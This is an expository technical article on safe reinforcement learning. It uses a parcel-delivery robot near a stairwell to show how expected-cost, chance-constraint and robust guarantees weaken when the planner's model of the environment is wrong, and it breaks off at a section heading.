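# Constraint and catastrophe guarantees in safe reinforcement learning when the model is wrong

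## What a safety guarantee promises and how the model behind it can be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires some measure of harm to stay below a stated level. Chance-constrained control, a related field of engineering, requires a machine to stay within its limits with at least a stated probability. Theorems in both fields guarantee that the limit holds if the real system behaves like one of the models the planner allowed for. Planners can seldom check this condition before the system is running, so it is important to know how much of the guarantee still holds when the condition fails.

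### A robot near a stairwell

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some *state*, the program takes an *action*, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. Each step brings a reward, and the *return* is the total reward up to the *horizon*, the last step that counts. Many authors multiply later rewards by a *discount factor* slightly below 1 so that they count less. *Cost* is a second total, computed the same way, of whatever the designer wants to limit.

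Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Each step is one trip, and the horizon is a shift of 100 trips. The long route earns 2 points a trip but goes through a narrow corridor, where the robot scrapes a wall on one trip in ten, at a cost of 1. The short route earns 3 points a trip and has no walls to scrape, but it passes the top of a stairwell. A fall costs 10,000, and the robot cannot recover from it. The fall is therefore a *catastrophe*, an irreversible event represented mathematically as a state the robot cannot leave.

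The *nominal model* is the planner's best single estimate of the transition probabilities. The *hazard* of a route is the probability of catastrophe in a single step. Under this model, the short route has a hazard of one in 100,000, and the probability of a fall over a whole shift on that route is about one in a thousand.

### Limits on cost, on violations and on catastrophe

*Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) covers how to design a controller that minimises one cost while other costs obey inequality constraints. For example, a radio transmitter gets each message through soonest at full power, so the designer minimises delay subject to limits on average and peak power (Zadorojniy and Shwartz, 2005). In safe reinforcement learning, a *constrained MDP* usually means the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost stays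 within a budget. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular formulations, and many of the field's best-known algorithms are based on it.

Suppose the robot now has a budget of 10 per shift, and we compare a policy that always takes the long route with one that always takes the short route.

| Per shift, under the nominal model | Always the long route | Always the short route |
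|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 200 | about 300 |
| Expected cost | 10 | just under 10 |
| Probability that the cost exceeds 10 | 42% | 0.1% |
| Probability of a fall | 0 | 0.1% |

Both policies satisfy the budget, and the short route earns 50% more. A planner that solves this constrained MDP correctly will therefore send the robot past the stairwell on every trip. Nothing goes wrong on 999 out of 1,000 shifts. But if a company kept 100 such robots working 250 shifts a year, replacing the broken ones, about 25 would fall down the stairs each year, and the company would still be within its budget for expected cost.

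*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example of the same flaw, without a catastrophe. The program can press "left", which earns one point and does one unit of damage, or "right", which ends the episode. Under an expected-damage budget of c, the optimal policy presses left each time with probability c/(1+c). With c = 5, the damage averages exactly 5 units but reaches 10 or more in about 16% of episodes. A policy that presses left exactly five times and then presses right has the same expected return and never does more than 5 units of damage.

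A *chance constraint* requires that the probability of violating a limit be at most a stated *risk level*. The idea came from the oil business. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recall that Standard Oil of New Jersey had to schedule its heating oil when demand depended on the weather. They first modelled the problem as a game against nature, but gave that up because weather does not behave with the "clairvoyant malevolence" of the opponent in such a game. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but no schedule could guarantee this in every winter, and demand had exceeded supply several times. So they wanted a rule that would hold almost all the time. Charnes and Cooper set out the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959).

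A risk level can apply to each step or to the whole run. Charnes and colleagues call these individual and joint chance constraints. If a shift consists of 100 independent trips, each with a 1% probability of violation, every trip satisfies an individual constraint at 1%, but the shift has a 63% probability of at least one violation.

The definition of a violation matters just as much. Suppose a chance constraint allows a shift's total cost to exceed 10 with a probability of at most 5%. The long route can never lose the robot, but it fails the constraint because random scrapes push the total over 10 on 42% of shifts. The stairwell route passes easily, even though it will eventually lose the robot.

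A limit on the probability of catastrophe solves this problem by specifying which event to avoid. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever enters an "error state", a dangerous state in which control ends. Limiting this risk is formally a joint chance constraint with a particular set of forbidden states, but the two differ quite a lot in practice. An engineer can count the violations a robot survives and correct the policy, whereas a robot disabled by a fall down the stairs provides only one data point. The relevant horizon is also longer, and a risk of one in a thousand per shift becomes 22% over a working year of 250 shifts. Bossens and Bishop (2021), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*, point out that any failure is unforgiving in a system without resets.

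### When a cost budget does limit a probability

The link between the promises is Markov's inequality. If the total cost C is never negative, then for any positive amount a,

P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C] / a.

With a budget of 10, the probability of a cost of 10,000 or more is at most 10/10,000, or one in a thousand. The stairwell policy almost reaches that bound. For a cost of 20 or more the bound is one half, and for a cost of 10 or more it is 1, which rules nothing out. So a budget d limits the probability of catastrophe to d/K, where K is the cost the designer assigns to the catastrophe. To limit the robot's risk to one in 10,000 under the same budget, the designer must assign the fall a cost of 100,000.

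Geibel and Wysotzki get an exact version by assigning a cost of 1 to entering the error state, counted once, and zero to everything else. The expected cost then equals the probability of catastrophe. They prefer this to a large penalty in the reward, because with a penalty the designer does not know how probable the error state is. They also think it wrong to combine an explosion that may kill people and a chemical plant's yield in a single number.

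Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of ever being unsafe is at most the expected number of steps in an unsafe state. The expected number can be far larger than the probability. A robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone once in a thousand shifts, for 50 steps each time, has an expected count of 0.05 per shift. If the program limits the expected count to 0.001, it rules that policy out, even though the probability of a violation is only 0.001. This error is on the safe side, because any policy that meets the limit also keeps the probability of a violation below or at it.

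Discounting errs on the other side, since a late disaster counts for less. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much. They start from a discounted cost constraint that, without discounting, would keep the probability of leaving the safe set below a risk level δ. With a discount factor γ and n steps, the constraint guarantees only δ multiplied by

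(1 − γⁿ) / (n (1 − γ) γⁿ⁻¹).

For γ = 0.99, the factor is 1.7 over 100 steps and about 30 over 500 steps, the length of one of the paper's ten-second humanoid episodes. A designer can cancel this factor by tightening the constraint in proportion. The paper nevertheless uses a cost constraint to train its robots, since the pure probability constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse.

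### Guarding against more than one model

All the numbers so far hold under the nominal model. The chance constraints of Charnes and colleagues likewise assume that the probability distribution of the random quantities is known. The *true model*, the transition probabilities of the system in which the policy actually runs, may well differ, so planners guard against a collection of models called an *uncertainty set*. (Control papers use "ambiguity set" for a set of distributions.) A *robust constrained MDP* requires the policy to keep its budget under every model in the set. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) writes this requirement as a limit on the worst-case expected cost. In its version, "nature" may pick the worst member of the set separately for every state and action, like the malevolent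 opponent that the heating-oil planners had dismissed, but restricted to models in the set.

For the robot, suppose the set contains every hazard from zero to two in 100,000 per short trip. To keep the risk of a fall to one in a thousand per shift, a planner must assume the highest hazard in the set and can allow only about 50 of the 100 trips past the stairwell. This protection reduces return by 50 points per shift.

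The theorem does not apply when the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set. This is *misspecification* in the narrow sense. Mankowitz and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any difference between the training environment and the one in which the policy runs, including differences that a good uncertainty set would cover.

### How the true model can fall outside the set

The simplest way the model can be wrong is that a parameter falls outside its assumed range. For example, a planner may allow for floor friction between two values, and a new floor polish may then push the friction outside them. Mankowitz and colleagues list worn parts and uncalibrated sensors among the causes, and their simulations vary parameters such as the mass of a pole or the length of a walking robot's thigh. Widening the range fixes this kind of error but makes the policy more cautious.

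A missing state variable is harder to correct. Suppose the planner's states do not record whether the floor is wet. The floor is wet one day in twenty, and the probability of a fall is one in 5,000 per trip on those days and zero on dry days. The average is one in 100,000, which matches the nominal model, so the guarantee of one fall in a thousand holds across all shifts. On a wet day, however, the probability of a fall is 2%. If the policy also favours the short route in wet weather, because dripping coats block the corridor, the average is wrong as well. Widening the range of the hazard helps only in part, because the risk at the stairwell depends on whether the floor is wet, and no single transition probability can describe it.

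The planner may also have given probability zero to transitions that can occur. Estimating probabilities by counting does this to any event absent from the records. If the true probability of a fall is one in 100,000 per trip past the stairwell, a log of 50,000 trips has a 61% chance of containing no falls, in which case the model gives falls probability zero.

Castellano and colleagues study limits that must hold with probability one. They prove that a planner can compute the right safety margin even if every transition probability in its model is wrong, provided that the model is "consistent", meaning that it agrees with the true one on which transitions are possible. A single dangerous transition that nobody has seen can therefore void the guarantee. Their bound on the data needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest real transition. For a problem with 100 states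 and 4 actions, a rarest transition probability of one in 100,000 and 99% confidence, the bound requires about 1.6 million samples of every state-action pair.

A wrong noise distribution may have the correct mean and variance but still misstate the extremes. Geibel and Wysotzki describe an earlier solution for a feed tank in a chemical plant, with chance constraints on the tank's level and concentrations. That solution assumed Gaussian inputs and linear dynamics, which made the problem tractable. But a chance constraint at a small risk level depends on the tail of the distribution, where planners have the least data.

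The true model can also change over time. Wheels wear, buildings change, and people may adapt to the robot or attack it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) lists changing environments and adversarial attacks as sources of mismatch, along with the gap between simulator and reality. The guarantee still holds while the model stays inside a set like that of Mankowitz and colleagues, in which the true model may be a different member at every step. If the model drifts outside the set, the guarantee no longer applies, and the original calculation doesn't show when that happens.

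The true model can also fall outside the planner's set of models by chance. Bossens and Bishop define their set as the models consistent with the samples so far, for instance a confidence region around the estimate. A 95% confidence region misses the true model one time in twenty, and a planner that needs such a region for each of 400 state-action pairs has to use a much higher confidence level for each one to trust them all together.

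### Measuring how wrong the model is

The literature repeatedly uses three measures of the gap between a true and a nominal distribution. A single trip past the stairwell, for example, has two outcomes, fall or no fall. The true probability of a fall is p, and the nominal probability is q.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. With two outcomes it is just |p − q|. *KL divergence*, here taken under the true model relative to the nominal one, is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

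p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A *likelihood-ratio bound* is a number M such that no event is more than M times as probable under the true model as under the nominal one. The table gives the smallest such M and includes a harmless error about whether the lift is busy.

| Nominal probability | True probability | Total variation | KL divergence | Smallest M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall: 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00099 | 0.0036 | 100 |
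| Lift busy: 50% | 50.099% | 0.00099 | 0.000002 | 1.002 |
| Fall: never | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | infinite | none exists |

Total variation hardly distinguishes the three errors. It only guarantees that an event's true probability exceeds its nominal one by at most about 0.001. An increase of that size is negligible for a busy lift, but for a fall that the planner put at one in 100,000 it would be a hundredfold increase. The likelihood-ratio bound distinguishes the errors clearly because it limits the factor by which a probability can grow, but it becomes infinite, and therefore useless, if the nominal model gives zero probability to something that can happen. KL divergence lies between the two, and it also becomes infinite in that case.

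The choice of measure also shapes the uncertainty set. Bossens and Bishop give the example of all models within a certain L1 distance of the nominal one, where L1 distance is twice total variation. Even a radius of 0.01 admits a hazard of about one in 200 at the stairwell, which means a 39% probability of a fall over a shift. No planner would use the short route at that risk. Recovering the set with hazards up to two in 100,000 requires a radius of 0.00002. A set defined by a finite KL divergence from the nominal model has the opposite weakness. However large its radius, it excludes every model in which an event with zero probability under the nominal model can happen.

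The same measures give the distance from the true model to the set, defined as the distance to the set's nearest member. If the true hazard is 1 in 1,000 and the largest hazard in the set is 2 in 100,000, the gap is 0.00098 in total variation and a factor of 50 in likelihood ratio. How fast do the guarantees on expected cost, violations and catastrophe each weaken as that distance grows?

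## How constraint bounds weaken as the true model moves away from the uncertainty set

If a policy keeps its expected cost within budget for every model in the uncertainty set, then in a system just outside the set it can exceed the budget by an amount roughly proportional to the system's distance from the set. The constant of proportionality is large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and costs of up to 1 per step, a total variation distance of 0.001 can add almost 10 to a discounted total that cannot exceed 100. This bound relies on guarantees proved for models inside the set, and some of those guarantees are narrower than they look.

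### What the theorems prove inside the set

Write U for the uncertainty set, P* for the true model, and J(π, P) for the expected total cost of policy π under model P. A robust guarantee with budget d consists of two inequalities:

J(π, P*) ≤ max over P in U of J(π, P) ≤ d.

Nearly all the work in this literature is on the second inequality. The first holds trivially if P* belongs to U and has no support otherwise. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) explicitly limits its constraint guarantee to "any MDP in the uncertainty set". The other algorithms below search for a policy in different ways, but they all take the worst case over U, so they all rely on P* belonging to U for the first inequality.

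Wang and colleagues penalize constraint violations using a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm raises the multiplier while the policy violates the constraint in the worst case and lowers it otherwise, updating the policy as the multiplier changes. They prove that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁴. The resulting policy violates the worst-case constraint by at most 2ε, provided the multiplier has not reached its preset maximum.

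Sun and colleagues bound the violation after every update, so their theorem also covers the policies produced during training. The bound shrinks with the square root of the step size, which is the KL divergence allowed between one policy and the next. But its constants are so large that, with four actions and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a violation below 1 on a scale of 100 requires a step size under 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. The theorem shows that smaller steps are safer, but nobody could train a robot with steps that small.

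*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that removes the leftover violation. At each iteration, the algorithm compares the worst-case objective, scaled down by a large constant, with the largest constraint violation, and improves whichever is greater. If the optimal policy stays within budget by a known margin ξ, the algorithm returns a policy that violates no constraint under any model in the set and whose return is within ε of the best. The number of iterations grows as 1/(εξ)².

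Their proof also requires every transition probability in the set to be less than 1/γ times its nominal value, which matters a great deal for rare events. For γ = 0.99, this limits the likelihood ratio to about 1.01. If the nominal hazard at the robot's stairwell is one in 100,000, the set can include a hazard of 1.01 in 100,000 but not two in 100,000. A KL-divergence set, the paper's main focus, meets the condition at the stairwell only if its radius is below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ganguly and colleagues list this condition as a limitation.

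*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) proves a bound with a similar restriction. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and improving an adversary that picks the transition probabilities. Its constraint cost, averaged over all iterations, exceeds the limit by at most an amount of order ε. The theorem requires an uncertainty set whose L1 radius is of order (1 − γ)⁴, or 0.00000001 for γ = 0.99. Allowing for a doubled hazard at the stairwell requires a radius of 0.00002, about 2,000 times as large, ignoring a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

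So for rare events and long horizons, two of these theorems cover only uncertainty sets too narrow to include a hazard twice the estimate. They may not apply even when the planner's estimate is very good by ordinary standards.

### Why reward and cost can have different worst models

Suppose the delivery robot shares a lift with people, and the planner does not know how long the robot will wait. The worst case for return is a slow lift, because the robot makes fewer deliveries, while the worst case for cost is a fast lift, because the robot passes the stairwell more often. Although no real lift is both slow and fast, a robust constrained MDP guards against both cases at once.

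The two guarantees remain valid because each is a separate bound, but the usual way of finding a policy no longer works. Under a single model, the return minus a Lagrange multiplier times the cost is the return of another MDP with an adjusted reward, which standard methods can solve. When the return and the cost come from different models, this combined quantity is not the return of any single MDP.

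*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the right Lagrange multiplier for the constraint may not exist. In its example, a program earns reward in a home state and must also collect a minimum amount of a second benefit, available only in an outer state. One action stays at home. The other stays with probability p, which can be from 0.25 to 0.75, and otherwise visits the outer state for one step. The worst case for the reward is p = 0.25, while the worst case for the second benefit is p = 0.75.

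With γ = 0.5, no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of the second benefit, so the threshold of 1 printed in the paper can't be met. A threshold of 1/9 shows the effect. The best policy that meets it tries to leave home 47% of the time and guarantees a reward of 1.700. The Lagrangian method instead adds the second benefit to the reward, multiplied by a weight. If the weight is below about 2.45, the optimal policy is never to leave, which violates the constraint. Above that, the optimal policy is always to try to leave, which guarantees 2/9, twice the threshold, but earns a reward of only 1.455. At the weight where these two policies tie, both score higher than the 47% policy. The method predicts a reward of 1.727, which is the average a planner would get by tossing a coin before the run to choose between the two. The difference between 1.727 and 1.700 is a *duality gap*. Under mild conditions,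 constrained MDPs with a single model have no such gap.

Ma and colleagues propose an algorithm that doesn't use Lagrange multipliers. It improves a constraint while the policy violates it and improves the return otherwise. Its bound on constraint violation includes a term proportional to the diameter of the uncertainty set, which is the largest total variation distance between any two models in the set. More training does not shrink this term, so a wider set weakens the guarantee even for the models inside it.

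Bossens and Nitanda's adversary avoids the mismatch by choosing the single model that does the most combined harm to return and cost. The constraint cost in their theorem is therefore the cost under that model, which can be lower than the cost under the worst model for cost alone.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy search can get stuck even when the right Lagrange multiplier is known. A small change of policy lowers the objective's cost under one model and raises the constraint's cost under another, and the two effects cancel. In the paper's example, which has two models in the uncertainty set, the policy where the search gets stuck is worse than the best one by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). For γ = 0.99 this is about 18.6, where each total cost can be at most 100. To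 avoid this, the paper proposes setting a target for the objective, reducing the larger of the gap to the target and the constraint violation, and then adjusting the target by bisection.

The paper claimed that this method always finds a near-optimal policy, but its main result is incorrect, according to an erratum now at the head of the paper. One step of the proof replaced a set with its convex hull, which also includes the points between the set's members. A simple counterexample shows the error. Suppose one player chooses y to make xy small, and then another chooses x between −1 and 1 to make it large. If y must be −1 or 1, the second player can always make xy equal 1, but if y may also be 0, the first player can hold xy to 0.

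*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, even if the uncertainty set is finite and the model can vary independently across states and actions. No algorithm can therefore solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. Deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints is also NP-hard. Ganguly and colleagues' theorem is consistent with these results only if its extra conditions exclude the hard problems.

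These negative results weaken safety guarantees inside the set less than they weaken optimality guarantees. When the worst-case model can be chosen separately for each state and action, a planner can efficiently compute a given policy's worst-case cost for the common kinds of set. The planner can then verify that the policy stays within its budget throughout the set, without knowing how much return a better policy would earn.

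### How far the cost can rise outside the set

The simulation lemma, introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), can extend constraint bounds to true models outside the uncertainty set. It shows that if two models have similar transition probabilities, every policy has a similar value in both. The same argument applies to costs.

Suppose that for every state and action the true transition probabilities are within total variation distance δ of those of some model P̂ in the set. Let V̂(s) be the *cost-to-go* from state s under P̂, meaning the expected discounted cost from there onwards, and let V(s) be the same quantity under the true model. Each equals the cost of the current step plus γ times the average cost-to-go of the next state. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

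V(s) − V̂(s) = γ · (average of V − V̂ at the next state, under P*) + γ · (average of V̂ under P* − average of V̂ under P̂).

The last bracket is the fresh error from a single step. At most, the true model moves probability δ from the cheapest next state to the most expensive one. If no step costs more than c_max, the cost-to-go lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so the fresh error is at most δ c_max/(1 − γ). The other term carries the difference forward to the next step, where it picks up another fresh error, and so on. Adding up the errors with discounting multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ). The result is

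J(π, P*) ≤ d + γ c_max δ / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, c_max = 1 and δ = 0.001, the second term is 9.9, so a policy with a budget of 5 may incur a cost as high as 14.9. This possible excess grows roughly with the square of the horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.9, it would be only 0.09.

A two-state chain shows whether this bound is realistic or just an artefact of the proof. The safe state has zero cost, and under the nominal model the system stays there forever, so the predicted cost is 0. In the true system, each step from the safe state has probability δ of leading to a second state, which has a cost of 1 per step and no exit.

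| Distance δ | Excess allowed by the bound | True expected cost of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 91 |

For small errors the bound is almost exact. For large ones it overshoots, and at δ = 0.1 it allows far more than the maximum possible cost of 100. A sharper version fixes this. Imagine running the true system and its nearest model side by side, with shared randomness, so that they make the same move with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. Their costs are identical until the first time they differ, and after that the true system can pay at most c_max per step. This argument gives an excess of

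γ c_max δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γδ)),

which is exactly the true cost of the chain. So nobody can improve on this formula without assuming something more about the system. The budget of 5 does not help much either. If the chain starts in the costly state 5% of the time, its predicted cost is exactly 5 and its true cost is 13.6.

The chain is so bad because the system can't leave the costly state. If it escaped with probability 0.1 per step, the same leak of one in a thousand would add 0.90 to the expected cost instead of 9.0. In the derivation, the fresh error depends on how much the cost-to-go differs between the possible next states, and these differences are small when the system soon recovers. A catastrophe is close to the worst case because the robot can't undo it. An error about whether the lift is busy does no harm if the cost-to-go is the same either way, and errors in states that the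 policy never reaches in the true system don't matter at all.

Without discounting, the excess over n steps is at most nδ times the largest cost that can still follow. The robot's planner allowed for hazards of up to two in 100,000 and therefore limited it to 50 short trips per shift, which keeps the expected cost of falls to at most 10 per shift if the hazard is within that range. If the true hazard is one in 1,000, δ is 0.00098 and the bound on the increase is 490. The actual increase is 478, to an expected cost of 488.

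### Small displacements and cliff edges

Total variation distance is a poor measure for many physical errors because it does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If a simulator predicts that a robot will stop at 2.000 metres and the real one stops at 2.001, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, which here is one millimetre.

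To turn it into a bound on cost, a planner needs to know how steeply the cost-to-go changes with position. Suppose it never changes by more than L per metre, in which case L is called a Lipschitz constant. Moving probability by an average of w metres then changes the average cost-to-go by at most Lw. The rest of the derivation goes through as before, so the excess is at most

γ L w / (1 − γ).

A cost such as carpet wear might raise the cost-to-go by 2 per metre, in which case an error of one millimetre per step adds at most 0.2 for γ = 0.99. But suppose the cost-to-go at the top of a stairwell is 0 one centimetre before the edge and 100 just past it. The Lipschitz constant L is then at least 10,000 per metre, and the same error gives a bound of 990, which is useless when the cost cannot exceed 100. If the cost jumps exactly at the edge, no finite L exists.

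The cost-to-go can also change steeply with the state when the cost per step does not. Let L_c be the Lipschitz constant of the cost per step, and suppose that two copies of the robot that start one millimetre apart are at most K millimetres apart after one step. Then L is at most L_c/(1 − γK), as long as γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99 and K = 1, L is up to 100 times L_c. If small differences grow by just 1% per step, the factor rises to 10,000, and at 2% the formula gives no bound. Small differences can easily grow this fast for a while in legged robots and in vehicles at the limit of their grip.

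The bound uses L, the steepest slope of the cost-to-go anywhere, so it is far too pessimistic for a robot that never goes near the stairs. A designer can reduce L by making the cost rise gradually as the robot nears the edge. If the cost-to-go rises to 100 over a full metre, L drops to 100 per metre and the excess to 9.9. But the robot will then avoid floor it could often have crossed safely, which lowers its return.

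### The price of a margin

If the true model may lie up to δ outside the set, a planner can tighten the budget in advance by the excess cost the bound allows. In the discounted example, δ = 0.0001 lowers the budget from 5 to 4.01. With δ = 0.001 it falls to −4.9, which no policy can meet because costs are nonnegative. The tightened budget stays positive only while δ is below about 0.0005.

Alternatively, the planner can use a larger uncertainty set. How much performance the robot gives up then depends on the largest hazard the planner includes. In the table, the probability of a fall stays at or below one in a thousand per shift.

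| Largest hazard in the set | Short trips allowed | Expected return per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 in 100,000 | 50 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 210 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 201 |

The short route loses half of its advantage with the first doubling, and has lost nine tenths by the time the set includes a hazard of one in 10,000. Further caution loses few additional points, because the robot already takes the long route on 90 of its 100 trips. A cautious planner can lose at most 100 points in this example, because the long route has no falls.

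Many problems have no such fallback. Suppose the robot must make all 100 trips within an expected cost of 10, and the planner widens the uncertainty set to allow a wall-scraping probability of up to 11% instead of 10%, and a hazard probability of up to two in 100,000. The long route, which met the budget exactly at 10%, now has a worst-case cost of 11, and the short route has one of about 20. Any mixture of the two routes falls between those costs, so no policy satisfies the budget.

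General-purpose sets run into this even sooner. Suppose the set contains all models within total variation distance 0.001 of the nominal one, and the system has a costly state with no exit. Some model in the set then sends the system there with probability 0.001 per step from anywhere, whatever the policy does. With γ = 0.99, every policy has a worst-case cost of at least 9.0 out of 100, including one that keeps the robot parked. Wang and colleagues use a set of this type, in which an arbitrary disturbance strikes with a fixed probability per step, set to 0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments. With such a trap and γ = 0.99, a disturbance probability of 0.2 would put every policy's worst-case cost above 95. A planner can avoid this by varying only a few physical parameters, such as friction or mass, but then the set again leaves out whatever nobody thought to vary.

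A single policy may also fail because different models require different actions. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, give a simple proof for rewards. If one action is better by some amount in one environment and another action is better by the same amount in a second, a policy that cannot tell the environments apart loses at least half that amount in one of them, however much data it was trained on. They note that safety has the same problem. If a robot beside a drop has a wheel that may pull to either side, it cannot correct for both possibilities at once. In their view, existing robust methods either give up performance or leave some risk from unmodelled dynamics. They propose that the robot infer its environment from experience, starting cautiously and relaxing as its estimate improves.

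The theorems themselves weaken as the uncertainty set grows, because most of them assume that some policy satisfies the worst-case constraint with slack, and a larger set leaves less slack. Halving the slack ξ quadruples the iteration count in the theorem of Ganguly and colleagues. In the method of Wang and colleagues, the upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier is 2/((1 − γ) × slack). With γ = 0.99, this limit is 200 for a slack of 1 and 20,000 for a slack of 0.01, and a higher limit means slower convergence. Once there is no slack, the hardness result of *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* applies. If a search finds no safe policy, the set may be too large or the search may have failed, and in general no efficient test can distinguish the two.

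### The probability that the set is wrong

All of this presumes that the planner knows how far outside the set the true model might be. Often the most a planner can say is that the set contains the true model with probability 1 − q. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it, and that for very small risks the chance of a faulty argument can matter more than the calculated number. For an uncertainty set, the law of total probability gives

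P(catastrophe) = (1 − q) · P(catastrophe, if the set is right) + q · P(catastrophe, if the set is wrong).

If a theorem limits the first conditional probability to ρ, the overall probability is at most about ρ + q, because the second can be as high as 1.

Suppose a planner uses a 95% confidence set to claim that the risk of catastrophe is at most one in a million. Then q is 0.05, and the bound on the overall risk is 5%, or 50,000 times the claim. The actual risk can be much lower. It depends mostly on the probability of catastrophe when the true model is outside the set, which the theorem does not cover. If that probability is one in 10,000, the overall risk is about six in a million, of which the one-in-a-million risk inside the set accounts for about a sixth. If it is one in 100, the overall risk is about one in 2,000, and the risk inside the set accounts for almost none of it.

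The bounds for models just outside the set can fill part of this gap. Suppose the planner is confident that even when the true model is outside the confidence set, it is within a total variation distance of one in 100,000 per step from the set. Over 100 steps, the probability of catastrophe is then at most about one in 1,000 if the set is wrong, and at most about 51 in a million overall. This bound is much lower than 5%, but still 51 times the original claim of one in a million.

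The planner could also use a higher confidence level, and as far as sampling error goes, the number of trips required grows surprisingly slowly. If the robot has never fallen in n trips past the stairwell, the upper confidence limit on the hazard is about ln(1/q)/n. Showing with 95% confidence (q = 0.05) that the hazard is at most two in 100,000 takes about 150,000 trips without a fall. Lowering q to one in a million raises that to about 690,000, or 4.6 times as many. Convention is probably a large part of why people combine one-in-a-million claims with 95% sets.

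But a confidence level correctly describes how often sets built this way miss the true model only if the trips were independent and the robot made them under the conditions it will meet in service. If nobody recorded whether the floor was wet, or if all the trips were made before the building changed its floor polish, more trips of the same kind do not reduce the resulting error. The q in the formula has to cover these possibilities too, and no formula gives a value for them.

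It also has to cover mistakes in the mathematics. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg count errors of theory, modelling and calculation among the ways an argument can fail, and the small literature on robust constrained MDPs already has two examples. One is the withdrawn result of Kitamura and colleagues. The other is the first version of the convergence theorem of Ma and colleagues, which left out the term for the diameter of the set because the proof mishandled a quantity that can be negative. A discussion on OpenReview, a public peer-review site, revealed the mistake. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they make it hard to believe that q is close to one in a million for a guarantee that rests on a recent and complicated proof.

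## Why the probability of a rare catastrophe can multiply while expected return barely changes

Suppose the delivery robot gets two sensors, either of which can stop it at the top of the stairwell. Each sensor fails on one trip in 10,000, and the robot falls only if both fail on the same trip. The planner treats the failures as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get a nominal hazard of one in 100 million per trip. The robot earns 1 point for each trip it completes, and it makes 1,000 trips unless it falls first.

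In the real building, one sensor failure in ten comes from low sunlight, which blinds both sensors at once. Each sensor still fails on one trip in 10,000, so testing either one alone would confirm the planner's figure. But they fail together on about one trip in 100,000.

| Over 1,000 trips | Nominal model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard per trip | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Probability of a fall | 1 in 100,000 | about 1% |
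| Expected return | 999.995 | about 995 |

The probability of a fall is 1%, about 1,000 times what the planner calculated, but the expected return is only 0.5% lower. On average a fall comes halfway through the run and loses about 500 of the 1,000 points, so a 1% chance of falling lowers the expected return by about 5 points. A robot certain to fall on its last trip would lose even less, one point in 1,000.

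The sensor error moves a probability of about 0.01 from runs without a fall to runs with one. If returns range from 0 to 1, this changes the expected return by at most 0.01, which is small compared with a return close to 1. But 0.01 is a thousand times the nominal probability of a fall. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) point out in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* that relative error, not absolute error, is usually what matters for rare events.

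A designer could make the return more sensitive by subtracting a large penalty for a fall. With a penalty of a million points, the expected return is 990 under the nominal model and about −8,955 in the real building. Nearly all of that difference is the error in the probability of a fall, multiplied by a million. The penalty doesn't help the planner estimate that probability correctly, which it still has to do.

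### The worst case for a one-in-a-million event

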